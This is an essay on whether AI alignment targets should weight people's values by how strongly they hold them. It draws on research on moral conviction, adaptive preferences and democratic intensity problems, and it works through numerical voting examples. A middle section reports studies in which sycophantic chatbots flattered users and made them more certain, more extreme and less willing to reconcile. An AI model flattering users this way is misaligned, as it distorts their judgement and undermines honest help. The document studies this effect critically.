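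This is a good argument for weighing one person's preferences against each other, but not for giving one person more say than another. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences as those of a single developer, and they divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation. Someone who offers $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements therefore gets the same scores as someone who offers $10, $20 and $30. This rescaling removes the difference that would be used to weight one person's preferences more heavily than another's. Removing it is reasonable because the second person may just be richer, or more generous with hypothetical money.

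The three arguments also require different measures of strength. Someone may be certain that an assistant should use British spelling but lose almost nothing if it doesn't. Concern about what people stand to lose supports weighting values by importance, while concern about capture supports weighting them by certainty or moral conviction. In the panel surveys, certainty usually predicted more stable answers and importance did not, so a developer can't assume that one weight would address both concerns.

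### Conviction and correctness

A strong value can still be mistaken. Across 21 issues that Skitka and colleagues discuss, the more people saw their position as a moral conviction, the more they saw it as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid everywhere (0.44). People on both sides of the abortion debate can feel this way, so we can't use the feeling to tell who is right. A person's conviction can also grow without their finding better reasons for it. In the studies Skitka and colleagues review, strong emotions predicted increases in conviction more reliably than beliefs about harm did.

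A defender of weighting could reply that developers are only trying to represent what people value, not to discover moral truth. This is fair, but it means giving up the claim that strong values are a more trustworthy guide. The case for weighting then rests mostly on the argument about what people stand to lose.

Conviction also has social drawbacks. In three studies, Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, found that people who moralised an issue were more likely to oppose compromises on it, punish politicians who made them and give up material gains. Skitka and colleagues describe other research in which people sat further away from someone they expected to disagree with them on a moralised issue.

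People with strong convictions may also care less about fair procedure. In one experiment, some participants got a say in how to divide a donation to a charity that took a side on abortion, and others didn't. Those with strong convictions about abortion judged the fairness of the choice of charity only by whether the charity agreed with them, regardless of whether they'd had a say. In another experiment, people who were sure a defendant was guilty judged his death equally fair whether the state had executed him after a trial or vigilantes had killed him before one.

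These findings complicate the choice of an alignment target, because an assistant shared by millions of people has to be some kind of compromise, and weighting values by moral conviction would give the most influence to the people least willing to compromise. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) also links moral convictions to political polarisation and the rejection of science and technology.

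Most of this evidence is correlational, and conviction has good effects too. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger convictions about it volunteered more to help refugees. Refusing to compromise can also be right, as it was for abolitionists. But some defenders of slavery were just as uncompromising, so a developer couldn't have used conviction to tell which side to favour.

### Strength that an AI can supply

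Even if strong opinions are hard to change, AI may easily make opinions stronger. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more certain and more extreme, while chatbots that disagreed did the reverse. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. Personal disputes show a similar pattern. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The published version reports three experiments with 2,405 people and concludes that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

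Discussing an opinion with an AI may make people more confident in it even when the AI is not unusually flattering. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that people's confidence in their opinions rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale after such discussions. The rise did not differ significantly between four AI personas with different levels of sycophancy. Some of it might have happened without AI, because people had spent time on the topic.

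A rise of this size could decide a close question. Suppose supporters and opponents of a policy both start with an average confidence of 3, and only the supporters talk to an AI, which raises their average to 3.38. If answers count in proportion to confidence, the supporters can win with just over 47 per cent of people, even though nobody has changed their mind.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat, probably because the AI also gave them useful information.

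But participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision. Some of this confidence was justified, since the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Confidence also rose on matters of preference, where there is no correct answer to check it against. Weighting answers by certainty would therefore favour those that people had just discussed with an AI over the same answers from people who had thought alone.

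### Doubt as a reason to count less

People may be unsure about a question because they have never considered it, or because they have considered it carefully and see good reasons on both sides. A filter based on certainty discards answers from both groups. In the kidney study, people who weighed more features gave less stable answers, so the filter might discard answers from some of those who had tried hardest to be fair.

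Weighting values by certainty would also reduce the influence of people who become less sure as they learn more. For example, a man might be sure that an assistant should always tell patients their full prognosis. If a nurse then tells him about patients who didn't want to know, his certainty might drop from 9 to 5. His answer would be better informed but would count for little more than half as much.

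This objection applies less to importance, because the man may care about patients as much as before. When people lack information, developers can supply it. A person with no view on how a system should rank transplant patients may form a clear one after reading how the waiting list works. Developers who discarded her first answer would be mistaking her lack of knowledge for indifference.

### Preferences shaped by deprivation

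People can also want little because they have learned to expect little. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Jayamma, an Indian brick-kiln worker whose employer gave women heavier work than men, paid them less, and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she saw this as how things were.

Nussbaum recounts the economist Amartya Sen's example of a 1944 survey near Calcutta that asked widows and widowers about their health. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent called it "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows tended to have worse health and nutrition. A health service that set its priorities by how many people complained would have favoured the men. Nussbaum adds that privileged people can become unusually discontented when they lose comforts they are used to, so giving strongly held values more weight might shift influence towards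 people who already have more.

Philosophers call preferences that adjust to what is available adaptive preferences, and they disagree about what is wrong with them. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distrusts such preferences because they form without the person's control or awareness. Nussbaum objects that this condemns too many preferences, since most children who dream of flying like a bird or becoming an opera star give up the idea and are probably better off for it. She argues that distinguishing their case from Jayamma's requires an account of what people have a right to expect.

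Some philosophers defend many adaptive preferences as rational, and would judge each by whether the person endorses it on reflection. A woman who comes to love one of the few careers open to her may have excellent reasons for loving it. Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the preferences in the standard examples are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some are irrational, because people can make an error of reasoning by changing what the reasons behind their preference mean. *Adaptive Preferences* reports that members of the public, when asked about a woman who endures domestic violence, tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and true to who she was. This doesn't settle whether such attitudes should count, but it suggests that many people would object to a developer who overrode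 them.

Attitude strength doesn't distinguish acceptable adaptations from harmful ones. Deprivation can leave people with weak demands, as it may have done with the widows, or with a strong attachment to a role they never had the chance to refuse. Weighting values by strength would give those demands too little weight and that attachment too much.

Nussbaum argues that a constitution should guarantee certain basic goods, such as health and bodily integrity, whether or not people demand them. An alignment target could similarly include protections that no survey result can override. Critics could call this paternalistic, since somebody would have to choose the protections. Nussbaum tries to limit the paternalism by guaranteeing opportunities that people are free not to use.

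### Intense minorities and equal counting

Democratic theorists have argued for decades about a similar problem, whether strong preferences should count for more than mild ones. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) describes two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Some theorists would let him have his way even if the other three all preferred to play bridge.

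In 1956, the political scientist Robert Dahl considered the same problem on a larger scale, where a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a large minority strongly prefers another. Kendall and Carey quote him as saying of majority rule that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". But Dahl didn't think constitutional or procedural rules could solve the problem, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on his book.

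Suppose 100 users say whether an AI assistant should raise moral objections nobody asked for. Sixty are against it and rate the issue's importance at 3 out of 9 on average, while 40 are in favour and rate it at 6.

| How the answers count | Against | In favour | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 60 | 40 | Against |
| By importance, with honest ratings | 180 | 240 | In favour |
| By importance, after 11 opponents raise their ratings from 3 to 9 | 246 | 240 | Against |
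| By importance, with everyone claiming 9 | 540 | 360 | Against |

Counting everyone's values equally gives the opposite result to weighting them by how strongly people hold them, if people report that strength honestly. But people who know about the weights have a reason to exaggerate, and in this case only 11 of them need to do so to reverse the outcome. The weights favour whichever side is less honest, until everyone exaggerates and the weights have no effect.

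Mr Smith's friends can see whether he is tired, and he probably wants them to believe him next time. A company that surveys strangers has neither advantage. Kendall and Carey doubt that polls asking how strongly people agree measure intensity in a politically useful way. They also reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail "just because they are intense".

A fixed budget would reduce the incentive to exaggerate. If each person has 100 points to divide between ten questions, putting more on one question leaves less for the others, and everybody has the same total influence. People could still misreport by putting few points on questions their side is sure to win and using the rest elsewhere. The budget also hides the difference between someone who cares deeply about all ten questions and someone who hardly cares about any, though people who believe in political equality may see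 that as an advantage.

Developers can sometimes avoid a collective decision by letting users switch the AI's moral objections on or off, so that both the majority and the minority get what they want. This doesn't work when other people bear the consequences, such as when a user asks for help writing fake reviews of a rival's restaurant.

### Who gains and who loses

If answers are weighted by certainty, dogmatic people gain the most influence. Someone who answers every question with a certainty of 9 has 80 per cent more influence than someone who averages 5, whether or not either has thought about the questions. Undecided people lose influence, and a certainty filter could exclude them altogether.

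Weighting values by stability may also reduce the influence of young people, who will live with AI systems longest, because values were less stable in the youngest generation of the Dutch panel. Most such surveys don't include children, so adults would have to speak for them even if every respondent counted equally.

Weighting values by how certain people are might give heavy AI users more influence if AI makes them more confident, but a rule that distrusts anyone with a lot of AI exposure would give them less. The evidence doesn't support blanket distrust. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than other people did (*p* = 0.02), so there is no sign that sycophancy misled them more.

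People who avoid AI might gain influence if strongly held values counted for more, since participants with stronger values were more likely to reject an AI's drafts in the experiment by Park and colleagues. AI has also had less opportunity to influence people who avoid it directly, but they know less about using an assistant every day. It would be wrong to ignore them for that reason, because a person who never opens a chatbot may still have an AI system screen her job application.

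### Three rules for people whom AI has influenced

Suppose the 100 users spend a year with an assistant that raises moral objections, and 15 of the 60 who opposed such objections come to approve of them. Developers could give those 15 users' views less weight, count everyone equally, or use signs of weak or changing attitudes to decide whom to question more carefully.

If 60 people oppose a proposal and 40 favour it, and an AI assistant then persuades 15 opponents to support it, excluding those 15 from the count would leave 45 against and 40 in favour, so the original majority would win. The assistant could still reverse the result under this rule, but it would have to change 21 minds, rather than the 11 needed if everyone counted equally.

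The rule also requires developers to know whose views the AI changed. A comparison group can show roughly how many people an assistant influenced, but not which ones. Some of those people may also have learned something, for example when an objection stopped them from sending a cruel email.

A similar rule against outside influence would have unjustly discounted the demand for clean water among women in the villages of Andhra Pradesh that Nussbaum visited. The women had no reliable clean water and apparently didn't think their conditions were unhealthy. They began to demand it after a government programme to raise awareness, and they wouldn't have chosen to go back to their old way of life. Accounts of legitimate value change try to distinguish such cases from manipulation.

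**Counting everyone equally** gives 55 in favour and 45 against. The rule is simple, outsiders can check it, and nobody gains by claiming to feel strongly. It also gives full weight to people who have changed their minds for good reasons. But it gives the same weight to views that an assistant has manipulated, and no extra weight to a minority with intense views.

If developers used the strength of people's values to decide where to elicit more carefully, they would return to the 15 people who had changed their minds. They could ask what had changed their minds, present both sides without using the assistant, and repeat the question some weeks later. Everyone's final answer would then count once. The opponents would win if at least six of the 15 returned to their earlier view, and the supporters would win if four or fewer did.

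Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, provide the nearest worked model for this, although they don't measure attitude strength. To save money, developers can have an AI predict people's preferences from profiles, but the predictions are less accurate for some people than others. Ding and colleagues have a limited number of questions to put to real people, and they give each possible question a priority of approximately

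(*s*/*M*) × *w* × (*U* + 0.5)^(*ρ* − 1).

Here *s* is the error that asking should remove, *M* is the number of comparisons per person, and *w* is any extra weight the developer gives a particular group. *U* measures how accurately the training data already represent the person, up to a maximum of 1. When *ρ* is 1, the last term has no effect. When *ρ* is −5, a person with a *U* of 0.6 gets about 2.7 times the priority of one with a *U* of 0.8, all else being equal.

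With human answers for only 20 per cent of comparisons, this method achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement in predicting preferences that true answers for all of them would have brought. The test used synthetic preferences, so real people may prove harder to represent. Some people get more questions, but every comparison has the same weight in training, so the design separates two things that a strength weight combines.

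A developer could adapt the formula to decide whom to question further, giving priority to people who care a lot about an issue but are unsure of their answer. Their answers are likely to be unreliable, and a wrong record would matter to them. A recent change of view after heavy AI use could raise their priority further. People would gain little by exaggerating, because the main result would be more questions.

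The extra questions take time, however, and might fall mostly on people who have little of it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory methods place the burden of explaining values on the groups concerned and could worsen existing inequalities. Developers should at least pay people for that time. Careful questioning can also influence people, especially if an AI asks the questions.

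This approach also wouldn't solve Mr Smith's problem, since his answer would still count only once. When a minority has much more at stake on a question, developers would need to give each person a fixed budget of points to spread across questions, or set protections that a majority can't remove. Some people will still be torn after hearing both sides, and developers could count them as half in favour and half against.
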